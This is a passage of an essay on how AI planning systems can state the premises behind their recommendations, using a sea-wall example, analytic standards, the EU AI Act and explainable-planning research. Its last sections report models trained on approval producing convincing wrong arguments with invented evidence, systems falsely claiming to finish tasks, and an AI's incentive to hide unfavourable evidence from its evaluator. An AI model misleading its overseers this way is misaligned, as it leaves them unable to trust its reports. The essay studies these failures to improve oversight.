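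The official can't tell from a 0.1 chance of blocking whether the AI based the number on the records of 200 similar projects or made it up. American intelligence agencies adopted rules about disclosing the basis for their judgements after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports of weapons in Iraq. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether someone might be trying to deceive them. They must distinguish what the sources report from what they themselves assume or conclude. When an assumption is essential to an argument or fills a gap in the information, they should state it openly, explain what follows if it is wrong, and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgement.

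Analysts must also distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how well the evidence supports that estimate. The directive ties likelihood words to ranges, so "very unlikely" means a 5 to 20% chance and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An official who reads "high confidence that blocking is unlikely" may think that blocking almost certainly won't happen.

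A statement of confidence is useful mainly because it shows her where to investigate before she decides. Suppose the AI thinks the chance of blocking is either 0.05 or 0.35, depending on who owns the land, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 0.2, which puts the expected cost of staging at £92.8 million, so on this information she should choose staging. But if she found out who owns the land and the chance turned out to be 0.35, she would build the high wall instead and save £5.4 million. There is an even chance of that, so finding out is worth up to £2.7 million to her. If the 0.2 had come from solid records, she would have nothing comparable to find out.

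Two smaller rules in the directive would also suit AI. Analysts must acknowledge significant evidence against their judgement, which for a water plan would include the survey of the limestone. They must also point out when a judgement differs from an earlier one. An AI system can give different advice when someone rewords a question. If an official is advised to build the high wall on Monday and the staged wall on Thursday, the system should disclose which premise changed.

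Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three premises behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgements. The third is the hardest to check for a forty-year strategy, and an AI could label every source and assumption correctly but still recommend a bad one.

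### An explanation in the evaluator's terms

A disclosure can contain the right facts in a form that the official can't use. Andrulis and colleagues conclude that when nobody can properly test a strategy, trust in it has to come from an explanation suited to an expert in the field who knows nothing about machine learning. They find existing techniques inadequate for this. Some mark the parts of the input that most influenced the output. This works for photographs, which people take in at a glance, but highlighting the influential numbers in a column of tide readings would not tell an engineer why to build in stages. Other techniques train a simpler model to imitate the complex one, but the simpler model would probably lose whatever made the strategy better than a human one.

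They take four requirements from scenario planning, the practice of preparing for several possible futures. An explanation should contain projections of the future, including what other parties will do. For the wall, these would cover the height of the sea and what the developer who owns the strip of land will do. The explanation should let the expert explore hypothetical scenarios, such as what the AI would recommend if the government announced that it would refuse permission. It should describe the risks that come from chance and from other people's unpredictable behaviour. It should also indicate how well the AI's model is likely to fit the situation. This last uncertainty is easy to overlook. If the model learned from coasts where the sea rose three millimetres a year and the sea near the town is rising by eight, its figure of 0.4 may be very unreliable, however many simulated futures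 it came from.

The hypothetical scenarios resemble a question people already ask each other, which is why they chose one option over another. Andrulis and colleagues regard explanations that compare strategies as especially useful to experts outside AI, but only three of the 13 papers in a review they cite offered them. ODNI likewise requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives. The town could also move its lowest streets inland, but the comparison of the two walls would not show that the AI had considered and rejected this option. If the AI rejected it because it assumed that residents would refuse to leave, the official might know that half of them have already asked to move. A list of rejected options is therefore most useful when it includes the premise that ruled out each one.

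In their 2020 position paper, Andrulis and colleagues leave it to future studies to show that such explanations are possible. They were writing about systems trained to play games, which produced moves but no text. A language model can now write a page under each of their four headings in an engineer's vocabulary, so it can easily meet the requirements in form whether or not the page describes what actually produced the plan. Explanations also should not always aim to build trust, because a good explanation of a bad strategy should reduce the reader's trust in it.

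### Signs of failure and what to do about them

Disclosure remains useful after the official has decided, since she may have 25 years to change course. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. It has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. Ambiguity is the more common problem. In one Army scenario, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. A single UN mission would not show that this was happening, and the planners could not find any one event that would.

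The oil company Shell did better when it was considering an expensive platform in a North Atlantic gas field. The plan depended on gas prices staying high, which depended on an informal European limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners worked out that the limit might end if the Soviet Union reformed, and they identified the people who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1985 Gorbachev brought one of the economists on their list to Moscow as his chief adviser. Peter Schwartz, who had worked in Shell's planning group, tells this story in a book, but people retell stories about signposts that worked more often than stories about signposts that didn't.

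For the staged wall, a planning application to build houses on the strip of land would be a good signpost, because it is public, hard to mistake, and filed before any houses are built. A flood would be useless as a signpost because it would come too late for the town to respond.

The RAND method ends with two kinds of action. A shaping action is meant to keep an assumption from failing, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. For Dewar's diner, who has an unreliable car, taking it to the garage is a shaping action and joining a breakdown service is a hedging action. The town could hedge by planning evacuation routes, and it could shape by buying the strip of land now. Suppose the chance of blocking is 0.3, so that staging costs £101.2 million, more than the high wall. If the town can buy the land for £5 million and this reduces the chance to 0.05, the total including the land falls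 to £85.2 million, well below the cost of the high wall. An official who could only accept or reject the plan would have missed this option, and neither she nor the AI could consider it until someone had stated the premise.

An entry for that premise in the AI's disclosure might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | The town will be able to raise the wall when it needs to |
| Kind | Assumption about the future, based partly on an environmental fact: the land behind the wall is empty today |
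| Source | The land register for today; for the future, the AI's own estimate |
| Likelihood of failure | Very unlikely (about 10%) |
| Confidence in that estimate | Low, because the AI found few comparable projects |
| If it fails | The town floods, at a cost of £300 million; above a 29% chance of this, the high wall is cheaper |
| Option rejected because of it | Building the high wall now |
| Sign that it is failing | A planning application for the land |
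| Possible action | Buy the land now for about £5 million |

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has transparency rules for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to rely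 on it too much, and disregard or override it.

Neither duty applies yet. The starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems was August 2026 until an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the Act's Annex I, such as AI built into medical devices and machinery.

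Even then, the two articles will not entitle the official to the entry in the table. The required instructions describe the system in general. Providers must include information that helps users interpret or explain an output "where applicable", but neither article requires them to list the premises behind a particular recommendation, the options the system rejected or the signs that a plan is failing. A manual could report that the system's cost forecasts were within 10% in tests, which is useful but has no bearing on the strip of land. The accuracy requirement also doesn't suit a forty-year strategy, which has no accuracy figure to report. And an AI that plans sea walls may not count as high-risk.

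The omission matters because the overseer needs the premises to make good use of the power that Article 14 gives her. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the ability to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. An official who may reject the staged wall but has never heard about the land can change the outcome but lacks sufficient knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, and suggests that explainability and the communication of uncertainty may be prerequisites for real control.

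It will also be hard to tell whether anyone has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist might tick a box if somebody has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI too much, even if she trusts it as much as before. An experiment would show whether overseers catch bad outputs, but it is expensive and its results may not apply in other settings. For a planning system, an auditor could delete the premise about the land from some reports and see how many officials ask about it.

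### Does full disclosure bury the reader?

A plan with 300 premises would take five hours to read at a minute each. Few officials would finish, and one who stopped after 200 would miss the premise about the strip of land, which is number 214. Andrulis and colleagues observe that even rules written for people to read become incomprehensible in large numbers. A company could also deliberately hide an awkward premise in a long list and still claim to be completely open. The AI Act requires information to be both "concise" and "complete" but doesn't explain how to achieve both.

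The objection is right about lists that don't separate important items from minor ones, but the official doesn't need such a list. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task, which for the sea wall might be the two chances and the interest rate. Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 important assumptions are clearly too many. They advise planners who must shorten a list to rank the assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing.

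They are wary of their own advice, however, and recommend erring towards inclusion and shortening the list only with the agreement of the leaders who will rely on it. In the 1980s, a planner shortening the Army's list would have been tempted to drop the possibility that the Soviet threat to Europe would disappear, but the threat did disappear.

The danger is greater when an AI shortens the list. If its training rewarded approval, it may have learned to rank awkward premises low. Even an AI without that tendency will leave out some of the worst ones if it ranks by risk. When it wrongly considers a premise certain, it gives it a probability of failure close to zero, and the premise falls to the bottom of the list, as the land did in the first calculation.

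It would be safer to rank premises by what happens if they are false, and to show each one's probability without letting it decide the order. If the town can never raise the wall, staging costs £60 million more than the high wall. If it certainly needs to raise the wall, the difference is £51 million. If flood damage is twice the estimate, staging is still cheaper. The premise about the land therefore comes first, however sure the AI is that the strip will stay empty. Experiments on readers would be needed to find out whether officials decide better with a short list than a long one.

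The premises that don't make the short list should remain available, and someone other than the AI should check a random sample of them. Suppose the AI shows the official ten premises out of 300, and the strategy also depends on ten of the 290 it leaves out. A checker who examines 30 of those 290 has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of those ten. If the strategy depends on only one of the omitted premises, the chance of finding it is about one in ten. Sampling will probably expose an AI that habitually hides important premises, but it will usually miss a single omission, which was enough in this town's case.

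## How can a system be built to state the assumptions in its plans?

An AI can disclose that its sea-wall plan depends on the strip of land only if the system keeps track of that dependence. Developers can write the premises into a formal model and have a program compute the plan from it. They can also divide the work into steps a person could check one at a time. The easiest option is to ask a language model what its plan takes for granted, but it is hard to tell whether the answer is complete.

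### Planning from an explicit model

A classical planner is a program that searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Developers describe the problem in a formal notation, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). They list the starting facts, the goal, and each action's cost, effects and preconditions, which are the conditions that must be true before the action can be taken.

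The sea wall example fits this format if simplified. Suppose the town can raise the wall only if it owns the strip of land behind it, and owning the strip removes any risk that the work will be blocked. Raising the wall costs £90 million and has a 0.4 chance of being necessary, so its expected cost is £36 million.

| Action | Cost | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the low wall | £40 million | None | The low wall stands |
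| Buy the strip | £5 million | The owner is willing to sell | The town owns the strip |
| Raise the wall if necessary | £36 million | The low wall stands, and the town owns the strip | The town is safe |
| Build the high wall | £100 million | None | The town is safe |

If the owner is willing to sell, the cheapest plan is to build the low wall, buy the strip and raise the wall if necessary, for £81 million. A program can find what this plan depends on by working backwards from the goal. Raising the wall requires the low wall and the strip, and earlier actions in the plan provide both. Planning researchers call the connection between an action and a later action that needs its effect a causal link. Buying the strip requires that the owner is willing to sell. No action in the plan makes this true, so it must be true already. The official can check this environmental fact by asking the owner.

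Causal links show what the plan needs to work, but not everything that makes it the best plan. For example, no causal link involves the price of the high wall, but the town should build that wall instead if it would cost less than £81 million. A program can find such premises by running the earlier test for load-bearing assumptions on every entry in the model.

The test can't assess options that the model leaves out, such as moving the lowest streets inland. The £36 million figure also looks like an ordinary price, although it depends partly on a guess about the sea.

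### Explaining only what the official doesn't know

A full list of entries would repeat much that the official already knows. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that an AI is delivering a soliloquy if it explains a plan only in terms of its own model. They propose comparing the AI's model with the person's and explaining the differences that matter.

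In their notation, M<sub>R</sub> is the AI's model (the R stands for robot), M<sub>H</sub> is the human's, and π\* is a plan with the lowest possible cost in M<sub>R</sub>. An explanation is a set of changes to M<sub>H</sub>, each of which brings one entry into line with M<sub>R</sub>. Call the changed model M′. The explanation is complete if

C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′)

where C(π\*, M′) is the cost of the AI's plan in the changed model and C\*(M′) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. In other words, the person would now agree that no plan is better. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that achieves this.

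Suppose the official's beliefs about the sea wall differ from the AI's model in four respects.

| Premise | AI's model | Official's model |
|---|---|---|
| The town must own the strip to raise the wall | True | False |
| Cost of the high wall | £100 million | £120 million |
| Chance that the wall needs raising | 0.4, for an expected cost of £36 million | Two-thirds, for an expected cost of £60 million |
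| Price of the strip | £5 million | £4 million |

By her figures, the AI's plan costs £104 million, while building low and raising later without buying any land costs £100 million. The land purchase looks like a waste of money.

To find the smallest explanation, a program starts from her model and tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. After each attempt, it runs the planner to check whether the AI's plan has become the cheapest. Here one correction is enough. Once she learns that the town must own the strip, she can rule out her £100 million plan, and the AI's plan at £104 million is cheaper than the high wall at £120 million. None of the other three corrections would have worked alone.

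Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before it moves. Someone who doesn't know this thinks the arm movement is pointless. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

A minimal explanation can stop being valid when the person learns more. The table compares the sea-wall plans in the official's model after different corrections.

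| What the official has learned | Cost of the AI's plan | Cheapest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £104 million | £100 million |
| The rule about the strip | £104 million | £120 million |
| The rule and the price of the high wall | £104 million | £100 million |
| The rule and the chance of raising | £80 million | £120 million |
| All four | £81 million | £100 million |

After the minimal explanation, she still overestimates both the cost of the high wall and the chance that the low one will need raising, and these two errors cancel out. If a builder then tells her the true price of the high wall, she will think the AI's plan is the more expensive one, although in the AI's model it is £19 million cheaper. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, calls an explanation monotonic if no further information from the AI's model could make the plan look invalid or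 less than the best. The smallest monotonic explanation here gives her the rule about the strip and the chance of raising, and leaves out the price of the strip because it never affects whether the plan looks best.

The search soon becomes slow, because four differences allow 16 possible models and ten allow 1,024. Chakraborti and colleagues speed it up by first trying corrections to actions that appear in the AI's plan or in the plan the person expected. In their tests on a standard block-stacking puzzle, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but with ten it took nearly two hours at worst. The share of corrections the reader needs to see also varies. On problems about a planetary rover, one or two corrections out of ten were enough, while delivery problems needed at least four out of five. The researchers created the "human" models by randomly deleting parts of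 the planner's model, and real officials may make quite different mistakes.

### Whose model is right?

For an evaluator, the main weakness of model reconciliation is that every correction moves her towards the AI's model. If the AI's model contained solid rock under the reservoir and the official knew about the channels in the limestone, the procedure would treat her true belief as an error. It also selects the facts that make the plan look best, so an unfavourable fact would appear only by accident.

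Chakraborti and colleagues note that the person might respond by negotiating a change to the AI's model, and that a system free to depart from its own model could offer explanations it "knows are not true". *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account in which the user can correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. An official deciding on a sea wall would probably do better with the whole table of four differences, headed by the rule about the strip, than with that rule alone. She could then challenge any row, including ones where the AI's figure is wrong.

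To draw up such a table, the system needs a model of the official's beliefs. The 2017 method assumes it already has one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic, because nobody wants to write out their entire mental model for a robot. It instead uses a language model to predict how the user's mental model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's records. If the official asks "Why are we buying land?", her question reveals which premise she is missing. Another approach, reviewed in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), produces one explanation that works for several possible users.

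It may also be impossible to show that a plan is the best. A water network combines on-off decisions with quantities that vary continuously, such as the level of a reservoir. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes that optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes reconciliation more generally as reaching agreement on some property of a decision. For the official, that property could be costing less than the high wall.

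### What happened when people tried it

In a follow-up experiment published under the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had people both give and receive explanations. In the scenario, a robot searched a damaged building while a commander outside worked from an outdated map.

In one part of the study, 22 participants played the robot and justified a route by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve were told only to show that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the commander's map and their own. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people do explain plans this way, but they seem to leave things out mainly when asked to be brief. Participants were more confident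 that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added their own notes.

In the other part, 27 participants judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually answered correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, every route was passable and the corrections came from the robot's true map, so the experiment doesn't show whether such explanations help people catch a plan that rests on a false assumption. It also used short routes on a map, which people can check by eye.

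The robot could instead avoid explaining itself by taking a route the commander already expects. In the experiment, such routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes. An AI that proposed only what officials expected would also need fewer explanations, but its plans would be worse for the town.

### Why this plan and not that one?

A contrastive explanation compares the chosen plan with another, called the foil. Model reconciliation normally uses every other possible plan as the foil. If the person names a single foil, the explanation can be shorter because it only has to show why that plan is impossible or worse than the chosen one.

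However, a shorter answer can leave a mistake uncorrected. Suppose the official asks, before she has learned anything, why the AI didn't recommend the high wall. By her figures the wall already costs more than the AI's plan, so reconciliation has nothing to correct, and she goes on believing that the wall costs £120 million. Giving her both costs from the AI's model, £81 million for its plan and £100 million for the wall, would be safer because she would notice the disagreement.

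A planning program can also answer her by trying her alternative. If she asks "Why not skip the land?", the program can rule out the purchase and plan again. The cheapest remaining plan is the high wall, so refusing to buy the strip would cost the town £19 million. She learns why the AI recommended the purchase and how much depends on it.

Few officials can write such a question in PDDL. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate the user's question into formal language, specialised algorithms compute the answer, and a language model turns it back into conversation, so the user can ask follow-up questions. Translating the question can introduce hidden assumptions. "Why can't we wait?" might mean waiting to buy the land or waiting to build anything, and the system could give a precise answer to the wrong question. It should show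 the official how it has interpreted her question before she relies on the answer.

### Letting a language model write the formal model

A language model can turn a description in ordinary language into the actions and facts a planner needs. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for the model to handle missing facts. A conservative system includes only what it has observed and plans a short way ahead, while an aggressive one fills every gap with an assumption and plans all the way to the goal.

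One of their tests is a search for a coin in a building with nine rooms. The language model isn't told how the rooms connect, but the aggressive systems can be given statistics, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. Conservative and aggressive systems reached the coin about equally often. With the statistics, the aggressive systems needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model than the conservative ones, but aggressive systems generally made more failed attempts. Those given the statistics treated them almost as facts, entering a connection with an 83% probability into the formal model as if it were certain.

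In the coin search, a wrong guess wastes one attempt and the system can plan again, but a town that wrongly assumes it can raise its wall may not get a second attempt. A formal model makes such an assumption visible. In standard PDDL, however, a fact someone looked up, such as "the land is empty", has the same form as something nobody knows, such as "the land will stay empty". Developers could attach a source and a probability to each entry, which is fairly easy when the entries are already separate.

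Alternatively, the language model can write the plan itself, with a formal model used only to check it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 50 tasks, such as moving hospital patients when some of the beds are dirty. The systems read the tasks in plain English, while a hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was possible.

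The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a complete plan. With every prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks included an action whose preconditions were not met. When systems acted step by step, the best one solved 40%. They could inspect the situation at any time, but did so before only 7% of their actions. Ten tasks had no solution, and systems recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts. These percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because the researchers tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which newer systems have overtaken, and deliberately left out models trained to reason at length.

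The checking method is still useful to an evaluator. When a complete plan fails the check, the checker identifies the first impossible step and the precondition it violates, such as the bed being clean, so she knows which premise was false. But a plan can pass the check and still fail in practice if the hidden model is wrong, and nobody has a complete model of how a town will change over the next forty years.

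### Dividing the work into steps

Developers can give the reasoning a fixed structure even when no one can write a complete model. Ought's procedure for reviewing studies of iron supplements, for example, applies the same yes-or-no questions to each study. If no study passes, the next step is to relax the original question and search again.

A system built this way can record each answer, so someone who disagrees with the conclusion can find the study they would have kept and see which question excluded it. They can also see whether the procedure relaxed the question, for instance from women in their thirties to adults in general, which a summary might not mention.

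Ought proposes that developers break a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, then collect human demonstrations and feedback for each. The system can also divide the task itself, since people can demonstrate and judge that too. In a question-answering system, one component might turn a question into web searches, another might extract relevant passages, and a third might summarise them. For the sea wall, one step could estimate the chance that something blocks the second stage, and the official could give that step to a planning lawyer without asking him to review the rest.

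Dividing a system's work into steps does not remove the pressure to train it for the final score. OpenAI's WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web, works in separate steps, but by Ought's account it learns whichever searches lead to highly rated answers, and nobody has to judge whether those searches were sensible. If raters like confident answers about iron, the system may learn to search for pages that make confident claims, even though its steps still look like a literature review.

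Ought suggests that a system could resist this pressure by having one component review every proposed change to the others. If adjusting a component would raise the overall score but blur its role, the reviewer would reject the change. Ought concedes that this assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and those without one. It also expects the pressure to ease as developers get better at building systems from separate steps.

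Even when a system separates its steps well, assumptions can go unstated between them. One step might estimate the chance of blocking over the next 15 years while another is based on the town raising the wall in 25 years. Both answers could be correct on their own but give a wrong result when combined. The choice of steps is also an assumption, because if nobody includes a step on who owns the land, no record will show that it is missing. The evaluator therefore needs to see the answers, how the system divided the question, and how it combined the answers.

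### Asking a language model what it assumed

A language model can also search a finished piece of work for choices that nobody asked for. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) does this for computer programs. Wu calls something an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program behaves as though it were true, and another choice would have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently.

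Wu's main example is a request for a login system that checks passwords. The resulting program protects the passwords with MD5, which is too weak for the purpose, and stores records of logged-in users only in temporary memory. The request didn't specify how to do either, and the program could pass ordinary tests.

AssumptionMiner gives a language model the request and the program. The model looks for every decision the request did not require and names a realistic alternative to each. It then records a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence level and a severity for each assumption. A separate step links each assumption to the lines of code that depend on it.

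Wu's benchmark contains 180 programs with 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per program. The tool is graded by F1 score, which combines the share of real assumptions it finds with the share of its findings that are real, and a perfect score is 1. The best combination of openly available models scored 0.82 when it only had to find an assumption of the right kind, such as one about error handling, and 0.66 when its description also had to match the actual decision. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and people verified them for only 30 of the programs, so the scores partly measure agreement with another language model.

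Assumptions without an obvious sign in the code are easy to miss. One program stored its users in an initially empty table in memory, and the tool did not report that nothing would be saved permanently. The tool also reported an assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, although the code had no such rule. Wu considers a missed assumption worse than a false one, because a developer can quickly reject a false one.

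The wording of the request also affected the scores. In preliminary tests on 30 tasks, asking the model for a list of assumptions scored 0.41, while asking for decisions and alternatives in Wu's two stages scored 0.59. Asking the model what it would want to clarify before starting scored 0.37, because its questions were about what might matter rather than what it had decided. An official might likewise learn more by asking which choices in a plan could have been made differently than by asking for "any assumptions", though Wu tested this only on code.

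In *HiddenLens*, Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026) look for assumptions earlier, in the written requirements for software. They define an assumption as anything a requirement leaves unstated that a competent designer would have to assume to implement it correctly. If a hospital asks for software that lets doctors update records "quickly", one designer may assume half a second and another two seconds.

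HiddenLens picks out unclear words in a requirement, has a language model state the assumption behind each, sorts the assumptions into categories and suggests clarifications. A person then chooses one or writes their own, and the program puts it into the requirement. On 312 requirements with 847 assumptions, HiddenLens scored 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a tool that looks for vague keywords. An assumption counted as found if its wording overlapped enough with a reference annotation, and the annotation procedure also used a language model.

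The comparison also shows roughly how much the separate steps contributed. A language model with a simple prompt scored 0.62 on its own and 0.65 inside HiddenLens. Better prompts, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, raised the score from 0.65 to 0.79. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from the prompts, though the separate steps made the process easier for a person to follow.

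HiddenLens misses assumptions in clearly worded plans because it starts by looking for unclear words and stops if it finds none. Yet Singh and colleagues, who built the program, observe that no wording marks a missing assumption. For example, "Build a four-metre wall now and add two metres in 2050" is clear, but it still depends on the strip of land.

Neither paper tests its tool on strategies, where the results would be harder to check. A person can check whether a program's login tokens expire by running it and waiting. A written strategy can't be tested this way until people carry it out, so often the only evidence that it relies on an assumption is an argument that it would fail if the assumption were false. A language model can also list sensible assumptions that played no part in how it arrived at the plan, which is the problem of faithfulness.

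### Changing a premise and getting a new plan

Once a system has stated its assumptions, the official should be able to change them. AssumptionMiner shows each assumption on a card beside the program. A developer can rewrite the assumption or pick one of the alternatives, and the tool regenerates only the parts of the program linked to that card.

Across the 180 tasks, these changes altered the program less than regenerating all of it did. The average difference was 0.24, compared with 0.55 for full regeneration, on a scale where 0 means identical. But only 83% of the revised programs were still valid code, while every fully regenerated one was. Most failures occurred because changing one assumption invalidated code linked to another. HiddenLens has a similar problem because it inserts each answer into the old sentence. One published result begins "Doctors can They should be able to see the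 patient's medical history".

Local edits are even riskier in a strategy. If the official learns that the owner won't sell the strip, rewriting the paragraph about the purchase isn't enough, because the town should now build the high wall. A planner handles this correctly by recomputing the whole plan from the changed facts. A language model can also write a new plan from scratch, but it may change other premises without being asked. The system should therefore compare the old and new lists of premises and show the official every difference.

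### Which approach suits a forty-year strategy?

All three approaches can work without an objective measure because none of them requires knowing how the strategy turned out. An explicit model gives the strongest guarantee, since a program can determine what follows from the stated premises and which premises, if changed, would change the recommendation. But it requires a complete set of options and costs, which the official rarely has when she begins.

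It therefore seems best to use a language model early, to suggest options and premises that people may have overlooked. The official can dismiss a useless suggestion in a moment and ask colleagues or another model for others. The estimates are better made in separate steps, so that a geologist can check one and a lawyer another. When only a few options remain, a planner or even a spreadsheet can compare them, as the table of four actions did for the sea wall. I don't expect this to find every important premise, but it would at least keep the search for premises separate from the calculation.

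## How does training affect the reasons an AI gives?

A language model that drafts a strategy, or lists the premises behind one, learned to write partly from people's ratings. If the raters can't tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound, training rewards both equally. The model's reasons might then become more convincing while the quality of its plans stays the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it.

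### Approval can make wrong answers more convincing

The researchers trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve coding problems. The training did not use the known answers. For the reading task, it used reward models that imitated human ratings. For the coding task, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because they had noticed that people usually check code with a couple of simple tests.

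People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people hired online had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
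|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading; visitors' votes on a chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. In the first row, the judges would have done better after training by tossing a coin.

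Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself, for example by arguing first for one option and then for the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Wrong programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't taking less care.

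When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The study used small models from 2023, and an official would spend longer assessing a sea wall than the ten minutes its evaluators had. But the researchers could detect the problem only because they had an answer key, which doesn't exist for a forty-year plan.

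Developers have since measured false claims in much larger systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which it removed the images from questions about them. The earlier model o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. A developer can evidently reduce a particular kind of false claim once it can detect it. But in April 2026, GPT-5.5 still falsely reported finishing some of the impossible coding tasks mentioned earlier. Greenblatt's impression that models oversell their work most on large, difficult tasks also fits Wen and colleagues' result, because people find those tasks hardest to check. However, none of this evidence isolates the effect of training on ratings, and the two tests again relied on facts the testers already knew, such as that the image was missing.

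### Rewarding informative explanations

Developers could reward an AI for its explanation as well as its plan. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, examines this idea, which Christiano raised as a response to the informed oversight problem. If V is the evaluator's rating of a plan and I measures how informative the explanation is, the AI's reward is

R = V + w × I

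where w is a weight added here to show how much the explanation counts. Saunders points out that the two terms conflict when an honest explanation lowers the rating. The AI may then withhold the explanation, or choose a plan because it is easy to explain well and not because it is good.

Both failures can occur in the reservoir example. Suppose V is the official's earlier ratings, and explaining the survey earns 3 points for informativeness while explaining the pipeline earns 1.

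| Proposal | V | I | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 2 | Reward if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, without the survey | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reservoir, with the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Pipeline, with an explanation | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

If the weight w is below 2, the AI does best by hiding the survey. If w is above 2, it does best by proposing a reservoir that it admits will leak. No weight makes the pipeline clearly the best choice. If explaining the pipeline earned 2 points instead, any weight between 1 and 4 would make it the best choice. But to choose the weight, the developers would need to know how much the AI could gain by hiding things.

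Saunders proposes letting the evaluator learn from all the earlier explanations. The evaluator rates each plan before reading its explanation, and she rewards only information that is new to her. When w is 1, the AI earns 8 + 3 = 11 points the first time it proposes the reservoir and reveals the survey. If it proposes the reservoir again, it earns only 2, so it switches to the pipeline.

This works only if training treats each proposal separately. Over five proposals, hiding the survey every time would score 40 points. Revealing it in the first proposal and then proposing the pipeline four times would score 36, because the pipeline's explanation is also new only once. An AI trained to maximise its total score across all five would therefore have an incentive to hide the survey.

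The explanations also have to teach the official something general. If she learns only that this reservoir would leak, the AI can propose another one in the next valley, so she needs to learn to ask about limestone. Saunders adds that an AI may be able to exploit a weakness in her judgement before it can explain that weakness, and that the method fails for any deception the AI can't explain in general terms. The reward for new information also has to depend on whether it is true, since an invented survey would be new to her too. Saunders proposes the method but reports no experiment.

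### Penalties scaled to the chance of detection

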